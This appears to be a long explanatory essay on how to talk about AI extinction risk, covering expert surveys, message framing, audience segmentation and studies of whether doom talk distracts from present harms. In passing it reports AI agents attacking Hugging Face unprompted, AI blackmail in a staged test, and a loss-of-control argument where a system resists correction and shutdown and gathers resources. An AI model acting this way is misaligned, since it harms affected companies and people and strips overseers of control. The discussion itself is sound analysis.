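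Researchers also disagree about what to do. When asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Miotti and colleagues claim that not building superintelligence is the only way to avoid extinction on which experts can form a consensus. They explain in a footnote that they mean only that superintelligence can't kill anyone if nobody builds it. That is true of any dangerous technology, and it doesn't show that experts favour a ban.

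Like the public, researchers worry more about other harms. In the same survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for very powerful AI with badly set goals. A smaller, newer poll by the trade publication Cybernews, from October 2026, suggests that many researchers still worry about extinction-scale risks. Of 103 researchers, 30.4% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

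### How to convey the disagreement

Well-known individuals disagree even more than the survey averages suggest. The estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01% (AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. The table below compares researchers' estimates from *Will AI kill us all* (2026) with results from two expert panels, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

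| Whose estimate | Of what | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | No date given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | Human extinction, if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown | Within three years | 70% |
| Panel of 272 experts | A catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | By 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
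| Median expert in the institute's panel | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By the end of 2050 | 62% |

The highest probabilities are not always for the worst outcomes. A speaker who says that "experts put the chance of an AI disaster at 62%" just after discussing extinction will mislead people, because an accident that killed 50 people would count as a disaster. An earlier tournament by the institute behind the 62% figure put the chance of extinction this century at about 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

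An audience member who asks a chatbot about the risk probably won't learn how widely experts disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the AI Impacts question. The median was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human experts gave. According to the paper, the models are probably echoing published polls, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

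A speaker can be candid about her own view and accurate about everyone else's. For example, one who puts the chance at 30% might say:

> I think there's about a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone. Most researchers would say that's too high. In a survey published in September 2026, about half of the respondents put the chance of extinction, or of people permanently losing control of their future, at 10% or more, though only one in ten of the researchers invited took part. Some famous scientists think the risk is close to zero. Nobody knows how to measure it, so I'll tell you why I'm worried and you can judge my reasons.

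This meets most of what Soares asks for. He objects to people hiding what they believe rather than to their tone, and he accepts that overconfidence can annoy listeners and cause a backlash. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he also criticises people who retreat to arguing from a "really small" chance. Yudkowsky, whose estimate is above 95%, should give that figure as his own, but a speaker who puts the risk at 10% is not being candid if they borrow the slogan "everyone dies".

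Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that the survey doesn't contradict their title, which says only what will happen *if* someone builds superhuman AI. A researcher might agree with that and still give extinction a 10% chance because she expects governments to stop anyone from building it. The survey cannot show how many researchers think this way. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that, because the stakes are so high and the basic case is strong, people should want very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. His argument requires less certainty than Soares and Yudkowsky's claim. It justifies precautions, though it doesn't settle whether a worldwide shutdown is the right one.

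Overstating certainty may also do harm beyond misinforming people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack linked to a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public online chat. It suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of how people had warned about AI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. One attack can't show how often warnings have this effect, but it is a reason for speakers to mention lawful actions that frightened listeners can take.

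### If the date passes and everyone is alive

If the decade ends without the catastrophe that Coxon warned of, many people will remember a false alarm and may ignore the next warning. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson writes that friends and relatives already tell him that people always expect new technology to cause a catastrophe and that it never does. He answers that no law of physics or biology guarantees that humans will always survive.

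The warnings of 2023 are a partial test of whether early alarm makes people dismiss later warnings. More than 30,000 people signed a letter demanding a pause in AI development, no disaster followed, and public discussion faded. Yet in September 2026 most Americans still saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The earlier alarm evidently didn't make people dismiss the later one, though AI agents had attacked a real company in the meantime, which may have restored some of the lost credibility.

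A 10% forecast of extinction isn't proved wrong if we survive, since it gave survival a 90% chance. Few listeners will remember this years later unless the speaker says it at the start: "We will probably all still be here in ten years, but I don't think anyone should take this risk with our lives." A speaker who gives extinction a 95% chance by a particular date can't use this defence, and should admit in advance that survival would be strong evidence against her forecast.

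Dates also change when others repeat them. Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. A reader who sees only the summary could decide he was wrong years before the forecast period ends.

Leaving out the date avoids this problem but invites the complaint in Barnett and colleagues' title, that nobody could ever prove the story false. A speaker can partly answer both worries by adding a prediction that people can check sooner. For example, she might say what she expects AI systems to be able to do within two years and promise to lower her estimate of the risk if they can't.

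## The case for starting with jobs, children and other familiar concerns

A speaker who starts with a colleague who lost their job or a teenager's chatbot doesn't have to defend a forecast about the end of the world, because her listeners can already see these harms. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting there. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They take existential risk seriously and want laws to reduce it, but disagree with MIRI and ControlAI about how to get those laws passed.

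Trippenbach and colleagues make a political argument for starting with familiar concerns. Governments tend to follow public opinion on issues that voters consider important, and leave the rest mostly to officials and lobbyists. In the United States, opponents of AI regulation have set up political committees to help elect sympathetic candidates, so leaving AI to lobbyists probably means few new rules. People who want regulation therefore need voters to consider AI more important. By November 2025, when the paper came out, three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement. But voters already cared about work and children, and a campaign could show them how AI affects both.

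### Why a familiar harm might hold attention

*Terror management theory* holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they reduce the anxiety by holding more tightly to their existing beliefs and sense of self-worth. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message such as "everyone dies" will catch people's attention but then lead most of them to dismiss it. They cite a 2024 study of advertising in which reminders of death made people more resistant to change.

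The theory's best-known finding has not replicated well. In the classic experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something unrelated, such as watching television. Everyone then reads one essay praising their country and another criticising it. In 1994 the theory's founders reported that American students who had written about death favoured the patriotic author more strongly. *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010) combined 277 experiments on reminders of death and found a fairly large average effect, but journals publish successes more readily than failures, which inflates such averages. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 1994 experiment in 17 laboratories and found no effect among 1,550 participants, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers.

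Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (2020) responded to an early version of those results in *A Word of Caution About Many Labs 4*, arguing that an effect appears if the analysis leaves out laboratories that recruited too few people. Pyszczynski is one of the theory's founders. The finding is in serious doubt, but one failed replication can't refute a theory that rests on hundreds of other experiments.

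Even a solid effect would not tell a speaker much about AI, because judging a critic of one's country more harshly is different from ignoring a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of the theory "inferential" and say nobody has tested it directly on AI risk. Some of their examples also count against it. They report that the public responded strongly to stories of teenagers' suicides, which are surely reminders of death. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing opinion. They explain in a footnote that schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, people will think about mass death when they can connect it with something they know. Talk of AI extinction may not move people because they can't make that connection, and terror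 management adds little to this explanation.

Trippenbach and colleagues have better support for this idea of connection in the *self-reference effect*, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. In a 1977 experiment, Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker found that people remembered a word better if they had decided whether it described them than if they had only thought about its meaning. A father who hears about a chatbot that became a boy's closest friend can think of his daughter's phone, but nothing in his life resembles swarms of tiny machines taking people apart, one of the takeover scenarios that Trippenbach and colleagues mention. However, the effect concerns memory, and a person can remember a message without agreeing with it.

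The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news coverage of the deaths of three people: a man in Belgium, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer in Florida and 16-year-old Adam Raine in California. A small rise in searches for "AI extinction" in August 2025 was part of the reaction to Raine's death. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile and don't show whether interest will last.

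A poll by Blue Rose Research (2026), an American research firm, suggests that naming a vivid cause can make people more concerned about a risk. It found that 56% of voters were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job when the question didn't mention AI. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it covers job losses from any cause, including AI. Chance may explain the four-point gap, but availability would also produce one, since naming AI gives people a story to imagine.

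Trippenbach and colleagues explain that a case like Raine's leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, so it is troubling that they then recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". A speaker who tells Raine's story and stops there will give some parents a false idea of the danger to their own children. She should at least add that a few reported deaths can't show how often such deaths occur.

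Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that an AI takeover had no precedent in human experience. That is still true, but since their paper appeared, the attack on Hugging Face has provided a vivid example of loss of control. This weakens the claim that only everyday harms can provide concrete cases.

### AI as one more reason that life feels insecure

Trippenbach and colleagues also doubt that most people think of AI as a separate issue. They point out that better-off people are more hopeful about AI and trust institutions more, while people with less money tend to be warier of both. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people see AI as part of "the system". Those who have done well out of the system expect to do well out of AI, while those who feel it works against them expect AI to make their lives more pressured and less stable.

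On this account, a warehouse worker on short contracts may dislike AI for much the same reason she dislikes rent increases and unpredictable shifts. A campaigner would only need to connect AI with the worries she already has.

In Seismic's 2025 survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The press release for *On the Razor's Edge* (Seismic, 2025) describes these concerns as AI causing "mass unemployment" and "replacing human relationships". Both are fairly extreme outcomes, and milder wording could easily have changed which concern ranked higher. Sixty percent of students feared they would struggle to find work. Among parents, 52% would worry if their child became friends with an AI and 69% if the child developed a romantic relationship with one, although the press release gives the second figure as 67%.

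Worry about relationships seems to have been more common than direct experience. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2024 American poll in which only 1% of young adults said they had an AI friend. The share may be much higher now, but in 2025 many people were probably reacting to what they had read.

People's worries about jobs go beyond pay. American unemployment was only 4.2% when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote, but people in their focus groups talked a lot about respect and about being replaceable. The evidence that AI had harmed workers was mixed. Some early studies suggested that it was affecting entry-level work, while a German study of the years 2000 to 2020 found no sizeable effect on workers' well-being. That study ends before ChatGPT's release, so it offers limited reassurance. A speaker who starts with jobs can be as alarmist as one who starts with extinction, so she has to separate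 jobs people have lost from jobs they fear losing.

British research gives the grievance account some support. In Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, 68% of people said the gains from AI go to billionaires and corporations, and 10% thought they would reach ordinary people. "It's for those people up there," said Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire. "It's not for us." Politicians' language may add to this sense of distance. According to Diffusion's *UK Compass*, they talk about AI as a journey, a race or a war, while the public talks about brains, machines, monsters and fakes.

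Futurion, a Swedish think tank, surveyed Sweden with Seismic and found that worry about AI increasing unemployment was more widespread there than in the five countries of the 2025 survey (Futurion, 2026). Sweden has strong unions and a generous welfare state, so we would expect less worry there if insecurity were the main source of it. But Swedes answered about a year later, after AI had improved a good deal, and people in the other countries may have become more worried by then too. Swedes also expected AI to worsen war, terrorism and crime but improve health care, which fits the claim that people judge AI through problems they already care about.

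People with a grievance don't necessarily make political demands. In the focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely connected the threat to those jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work. Yet they began their research because AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue in such countries. A campaigner's audience may agree with her about insecure work without having any demands to make of the government.

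If a speaker succeeds in making AI a political grievance, the issue may become associated with one party. Diffusion reports that 63.5% of Britons want to rein in the "unchecked power" of the American billionaires behind AI, and says this view crosses party lines. But support ranges from 90% of Green voters to 47% of Conservatives, even though the wording invites agreement. A commentary in Social Europe on a nine-country survey warns the European left against a culture war in which it "owns the fear and the right owns the future". A speaker who needs support from both sides may do better to talk about children, which Trippenbach and colleagues describe as a bipartisan concern.

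### How Seismic divided the public

To find out which people would be easiest to mobilise, Seismic also asked its about 10,000 respondents fifteen questions it had designed to divide opinion. Each question showed two opposing statements, and respondents chose a position on a scale between them. An invented example is a scale from "AI will create more jobs than it destroys" to "AI will destroy more jobs than it creates".

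Answers to such questions overlap, since someone who expects job losses will often expect lower wages too. Seismic therefore used *principal component analysis*, which replaces the answers with a smaller number of combined scores. Without this step, a survey with five questions about work and one about family would sort people mainly by their views on work. The three most informative scores accounted for 49% of the variation in answers.

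Seismic then fitted a *Gaussian mixture model*, which treats the public as a set of overlapping clouds of people with similar scores:

p(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, C₁) + … + π₂₀N(x | μ₂₀, C₂₀)

*x* is one person's scores, and *p(x)* is how common that combination is. Each *N* is a bell-shaped cloud with centre *μ* and spread *C*, and *π* is the share of people in it. A computer fits the clouds to the survey as closely as possible and calculates each respondent's probability of belonging to each cloud. Seismic assigned everyone to their most probable cloud, or *segment*. Someone with a 35% chance of belonging to one segment and a 34% chance of belonging to another counts as a full member of the first.

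More clouds will generally fit the answers better, so Seismic needed a rule for when to stop adding them. It used the *Bayesian information criterion*:

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

*L* measures how well the model fits, *k* is the number of quantities the computer estimates and *n* is the number of respondents. A lower score is better. With 10,000 respondents, log *n* is about 9.2, so each additional quantity has to raise log *L* by more than about 4.6 to lower the score. Seismic chose twenty segments on this basis. It then selected five whose members were more concerned about AI, or felt their jobs were more exposed to it, and were also more likely to take civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues concentrate on two of the five.

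*Tech-Positive Urbanites* are well-educated and politically active, and most have mid-level white-collar jobs, often technical ones. They use AI enthusiastically and are more willing than average to let it manage their money or mentor their children. They are also twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. Some are bitter about who benefits. One participant in an Illinois focus group complained that "the tech bros" see only dollar signs. Campaigners could easily overlook this group by assuming that anyone who likes AI has no fear of it.

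*World Guardians* are more affluent, a little older and socially progressive. They prefer traditional television news, and they vote and sign petitions. They don't feel that AI threatens their own jobs much, but they are almost twice as likely as average to worry that it will make life harder for future generations. Fifty-seven percent worry about AI making decisions in war, and 49% worry about AI replacing human relationships. Sixty percent think there is too little regulation.

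Neither group quite fits the grievance account, which is about people whom the system has failed. World Guardians are fairly well-off, and many Tech-Positive Urbanites have good jobs. World Guardians also worry more about the wider world than about themselves, so the advice to make AI personal may not suit them. A speaker could probably raise the risk of losing control of military AI with them straight away.

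Seismic estimates that the five countries have 20.2 million Tech-Positive Urbanites and 31.2 million World Guardians, together about one in nine of their roughly 470 million adults. These estimates can help a campaign decide where to advertise and which concerns to ask about first. But the model would divide people into segments even if opinion varied smoothly, with no natural gaps between groups. Diffusion's *California AI Compass* used a different kind of cluster analysis on a survey of 1,400 Californians. *The Californian AI Compass*, also from Diffusion, describes five "mindsets", compared with Seismic's twenty segments. The number of groups depends partly on the questions and the method, so both can be useful summaries.

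Seismic also chose its five segments because they scored high on concern and civic action, so their members would be expected to be concerned and active. Some of them would probably score closer to average in a new survey, since choosing the highest scorers includes some who scored high by chance. Most importantly, the survey describes people at one moment, so it can't show that a message about jobs would lead a Tech-Positive Urbanite to do anything she wouldn't have done anyway. Seismic's founder, Sander Volten, called the five segments "tinder-dry", but nobody had yet tried to mobilise them. Trippenbach and colleagues later tested 18 messages on a separate sample of Americans, but they report the results by age, sex, vote and similar categories, not by segment.

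### Is this a bait and switch?

A campaigner who fears extinction but recruits parents by talking about chatbots may seem to be using a bait and switch, like a shop that advertises a cheap television and then pushes customers towards an expensive one. Suppose a mother joins a campaign to protect teenagers and learns a year later that its leaders mainly want to prevent an AI takeover. She could reasonably feel used.

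Trippenbach and colleagues explain how the two aims fit together, though they don't address this charge by name. Laws that protect teenagers from chatbots could require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could use the same rules and inspectors against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, in which campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a shared agenda. On this view there is no switch, because the mother would get the protection she asked for, and it would also help with a danger she hadn't considered.

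Advocates of starting with familiar concerns admit that the approach might not work. A government could impose age limits on chatbots and consider the matter closed, or opponents could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. It is an empirical question whether support for action on everyday harms carries over to catastrophic ones.

The reply is weakest on jobs, which Trippenbach and colleagues consider one of their two best themes. Their example of a useful law comes from cases of suicide. Safety tests and audits would not save a call-centre worker's job, and a reliable, well-audited AI might replace her sooner. Redundancy pay, retraining or a stronger union would help her more, but none of these would stop an AI system from escaping human control. A reader of Transformer made a related complaint about an opinion piece in favour of giving unemployed people more of a voice in AI safety campaigns.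 The reader wrote that job loss is a problem of governance, not safety. That definition of safety is narrow, but the reader is right that the two problems can need different solutions.

This strategy raises a question of honesty even if it works. Trippenbach and colleagues explain their hopes about catastrophic risk to fellow specialists, while the public would hear mainly about jobs and children. Their paper is public, so a hostile journalist could quote it to the parents. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* has already accused effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, of recruiting people through global poverty while its leaders cared most about AI. The account is hostile, but it shows how such a strategy can look to outsiders.

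A speaker can start with a harm she cares about without deceiving anyone, as long as she doesn't exaggerate her concern or hide what she wants the audience to support. Near the start of a talk about chatbots, she could say, "I also worry that people could lose control of much more powerful systems, and I'm happy to talk about that too." Some listeners may lose interest, but she probably won't distract the others from present harms. According to a University of Zurich summary of research by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, people remained aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings.

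The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* similarly advises speakers to begin with real incidents, such as deepfake frauds, a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide and AI systems that blackmailed people, and then to help listeners understand future dangers. How big a step this is depends on the incident, though the guide calls it "a small step". A criminal directs a deepfake fraud, so it is weak evidence about whether AI might act against everyone's wishes. The blackmail is more relevant, provided the speaker also mentions that researchers set up the situation as a test.

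## The case for explaining AI as a technology that people design and control

In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to talk about social issues, advises speakers to present AI as a technology that people design and can control. A listener who hears that a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide may picture a machine turning on a child. The institute would probably want her to ask who built the chatbot and why no law stopped them from offering it to children.

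The case for this advice is that people rarely organise against something they see as a force of nature. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, said he could do nothing to control AI. But executives decide whether to buy the trucks, officials decide whether to allow them on the road, and pressure can change their minds. FrameWorks also argues that many of the worst harms come from software that scores people for government agencies, which people watching for robots are unlikely to notice.

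### Four ways of thinking about AI

FrameWorks uses the term *cultural mindset* for a tacit, shared way of thinking through which people interpret an issue. If a man tells a pollster that he opposes AI in hospitals, the mindset is the assumption behind his answer, perhaps that only humans can care for patients. People hold several mindsets at once, and what they have just heard affects which one they use.

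The research began with 25 two-hour interviews about policing, child welfare and health care, described in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte et al., 2021). The 2026 report describes four mindsets as obstacles.

*AI as innovation* is the assumption that technology exists to make life easier and is therefore basically good. Interviewees thought of Alexa and Fitbit more readily than of robots taking over, and they often overlooked older uses of AI such as Google's search engine.

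*AI versus humans* treats AI as a rival that will take people's jobs, make them lazy or eventually rule them. One interviewee said that robots caring for children or the sick were as unrealistic as "a dress made of water". FrameWorks thinks that presenting AI as a rival hides the people who make it and the officials who act on its results.

People who think of AI as a consumer product ask who can afford it. If a speaker tells them AI harms poor families, they may conclude that poor families need better gadgets, when the speaker meant that a program had judged those families unfairly.

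The last mindset is *bad actors, not rigged systems*. People assume that technology is objective, so they blame any harm on a glitch or on someone who misused it. They can also be relaxed about surveillance because they expect it to catch only wrongdoers. One interviewee suggested implanting chips in at-risk children so that social workers could watch them at all hours.

Recent polls support some of these findings more than others. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, more people worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting alone, which fits the "bad actors" mindset. But the FrameWorks interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, and Americans have grown more worried about AI since then, so fewer people may now assume that AI is basically good. FrameWorks calls these mindsets obstacles because they get in the way of its own message, but they can still be accurate. Some employers,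 for example, are trying to replace workers with AI.

### What FrameWorks advises people to say

A speaker should first define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. She should then add that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are", but never say this without defining AI first. Next, she should explain that people choose the data, clean it, test the program and decide what to do with its results.

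FrameWorks explains bias with a policing example, in which the result can be unfair even if nobody is prejudiced. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but officers patrol one twice as heavily and make 100 arrests there and 50 in the other (invented figures). A program that learns from arrests will rate the first neighbourhood twice as risky. If the police chief then sends more patrols there, they will make even more arrests, which will seem to confirm the program's rating.

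Speakers can make the point quickly by saying that AI *echoes* and *amplifies* society's biases. FrameWorks also tried comparing AI to steroids, a telescope, a rigged game and a woodworking saw, but doesn't recommend those comparisons. It warns that listeners may think AI is echoing one programmer's prejudice, so it advises speakers to add that powerful companies control the data. The speaker presents the whole subject as an issue of power and social justice, and appeals to the belief that everyone deserves fair treatment.

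Concrete examples only help if they are right, and FrameWorks' health care example is confusing. In it, an insurer's program treats low past spending as a sign of high risk, and this excludes Black patients, who have spent less, from extra care. A program that predicts need from spending would normally rate these patients as low risk and exclude them for that reason. The result is equally unfair, but a nurse in the audience might notice the mistake and doubt the rest of the talk.

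*Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit FrameWorks published in August, turns this advice into a checklist. It is written for "progressive movements", and its sample message mentions equity and historically marginalised communities. About 40% of the people in FrameWorks' surveys were Republicans or leaned Republican, but the published results don't show whether the messages worked as well on them as on the other respondents.

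### What the tests found

In a pilot survey, 250 people rated nine statements about AI, read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. Their understanding improved on average, although only 21% said it had changed. Every participant read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

The main evidence comes from three online surveys of 7,867 American adults (1,557, then 2,931, then 3,379). FrameWorks randomly assigned people to read one of several short messages or, in the control group, nothing. Readers had to keep the message on screen for at least 30 seconds before answering questions, and FrameWorks converted their answers to scores from 0 to 100. The table shows the effects printed in the methods supplement.

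| Message | Belief | Change compared with reading nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57% |
| Biased data produce biased results (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −2.99% and −3.23% |
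| Biased data produce biased results (two versions) | Biased AI, or biased generative AI, causes harm | +2.75% to +7.24% |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.42% and −6.23% |

These changes are small. If the control group's average score on a belief were 60, a score 6.5% higher would be about 64. The effect of the plain echo message was not statistically significant, and the amplifier's effect on beliefs about harm was marginal.

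Some of the larger effects may be due to chance. FrameWorks tested 32 messages, each on several outcomes. Five outcomes per message would make 160 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about eight would look significant even if no message had any effect. The supplement describes no correction for this. People also answered right after reading, so those who read that AI "doesn't work without the people who design, test, and use it" may have been repeating the message.

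FrameWorks also asked people about policies, such as letting citizens sue AI companies, but its charts show no effects on policy support. The August toolkit nevertheless tells campaigners that talking about power "increases support for regulation and oversight". The published evidence for that claim is a set of interviews in which people suggested more regulation after reading such a message.

The surveys are also old. FrameWorks says the three waves ran from July 2022 to March 2023, but also says in the same document that testing began in December 2022. Either way, the surveys ended more than three years before the Hugging Face attack, and the misconception that "AI doesn't need humans" was easier to correct at the time of the surveys than it is now.

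### Is fear of an AI takeover a misconception?

FrameWorks also held six online group sessions with 36 people in August 2023 and interviewed 50 people in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024. Some participants began by arguing that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. When they read that AI is not conscious, they seemed reassured and began to discuss it as something people control.

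FrameWorks counts this as a success. It describes takeover fears as "unrealized dystopian concerns" and wants existential fears "pushed to the background" so that people can concentrate on what they can change. MIRI or ControlAI would say that the participants left less worried about a real danger, and for a bad reason. Neither side should rely heavily on the finding, because it comes from conversations with a small number of people and none of the survey questions were about fear of a takeover.

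It is easier to check whether the reassurance makes sense. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual argument for loss of control in five steps. Suppose an airline puts an AI system in charge of reducing delays:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want. The system might cancel every flight that looks likely to be late, since a cancelled flight never arrives late.
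2. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. The system can't reduce delays if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep running and to acquire more computers.
3. An AI system that can improve itself might become far more capable than people in a short time.
4. When the airline notices the cancellations and tries to correct the system, the system may resist, because the correction would stop it from meeting its target.
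5. If the system is much better than people at planning and persuasion, they may be unable to regain control.

None of these steps requires the system to feel or be aware of anything. A chess program defends its king without fearing for it, and the attack on Hugging Face was real whether or not the agents were conscious. Someone could reasonably reject the third step or doubt that real systems will pursue goals so persistently, but "AI is not conscious" isn't an objection to any of the five steps.

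The line about consciousness does help with a different mistake, which is expecting AI to hate us like the machines in *Terminator*. Current systems don't work that way. Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of claims about AI, argues in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) that today's tools have little in common with the thinking, feeling AI of fiction. To correct the film without promising that nothing can go wrong, a speaker could say, "There's no good evidence that AI is conscious, but software doesn't have to be conscious to do a lot of damage."

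FrameWorks also warns that people who hear that AI has no feelings may decide it must be objective, and therefore advises speakers to follow that statement with an explanation of bias.

### Being responsible for AI and being able to control it

FrameWorks' advice switches between the claims that people are responsible for AI and that people can control it. These sound alike, but people can be responsible for something they can't control. For example, engineers are responsible for a bridge that collapses, even though they can't stop the collapse once it starts.

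Campaigners who warn that AI could cause extinction agree with FrameWorks that people are responsible for how AI turns out. ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence, which makes sense only if people can still decide whether to build it. MIRI could use the toolkit's description of AI outcomes as "design choices, not fate" to argue for a shutdown.

They disagree about whether people would still have control later. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct what they call the checkpoints argument, which holds that people would have many chances to step in before AI could destroy them. The psychologist Steven Pinker responds to the idea of a doomsday computer with "don't build one". Others add that AI will depend on people for electricity and chips until machines run the whole economy, and that governments can refuse to give it weapons. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive,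 asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off.

Swoboda and colleagues accept the checkpoints that come before anyone builds a superintelligence. They doubt the later ones, because a system much cleverer than people could earn money, impersonate officials or talk someone into leaving it switched on. This reply assumes that such a system would be good at almost everything, which many sceptics don't accept. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk. But the objection is fair to put to a speaker who says only that humans control AI. She could say that they control it now and should make sure they can keep doing so.

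FrameWorks' language fits some kinds of AI better than others. The August toolkit extends the definition of AI to include using patterns "to make predictions or support decisions". This wording fits a program that scores a family's risk for a social worker, who then decides whether to visit. It poorly describes agents that break into a company's computers without a person approving each step.

The toolkit also tells speakers not to describe AI as if it had its own intentions or agency. A speaker who follows this rule might say that OpenAI ran a hacking test with reduced safeguards and that its software attacked another company. This correctly places responsibility on OpenAI, but she should add that nobody told the software to attack.

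The toolkit also includes the line "AI doesn't replace human judgment", but a translator who has lost her job to a chatbot will disagree. FrameWorks could reply that her employer, not AI, replaced her. That wording is better because it makes clear that her complaint is with her employer.

### The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Many critics would go further than FrameWorks and say that warnings of extinction do harm. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of language models. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* objects to the letter and blames the harms of AI on "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters,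 "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Time and money are limited, so a minister who spends the year on hypothetical superintelligence may never write rules on facial recognition. If police arrest a man because the software confused him with someone else, he needs those rules this year. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, lists wrongful arrests among existing dangers, along with surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography.

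Bender and Hanna later argued in a book, summarised in Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, that talk of doom is itself hype because it suggests that AI has extraordinary powers and that the public must trust its makers to save humanity. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender says that companies use such warnings to distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Unlike the point about limited time, this part of the argument depends on distrust of AI company leaders.

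One claim is that people who hear about extinction stop worrying about present harms. The other is that governments, journalists and funders neglect present harms, even if the public doesn't.

### Testing the claim on newspaper headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the first claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

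Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. The headlines were about existential risk for one group, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation for another, and AI's benefits for the third. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in topic.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of *immediate* risks. A minus sign would suggest that the headlines distracted people from those risks.

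| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
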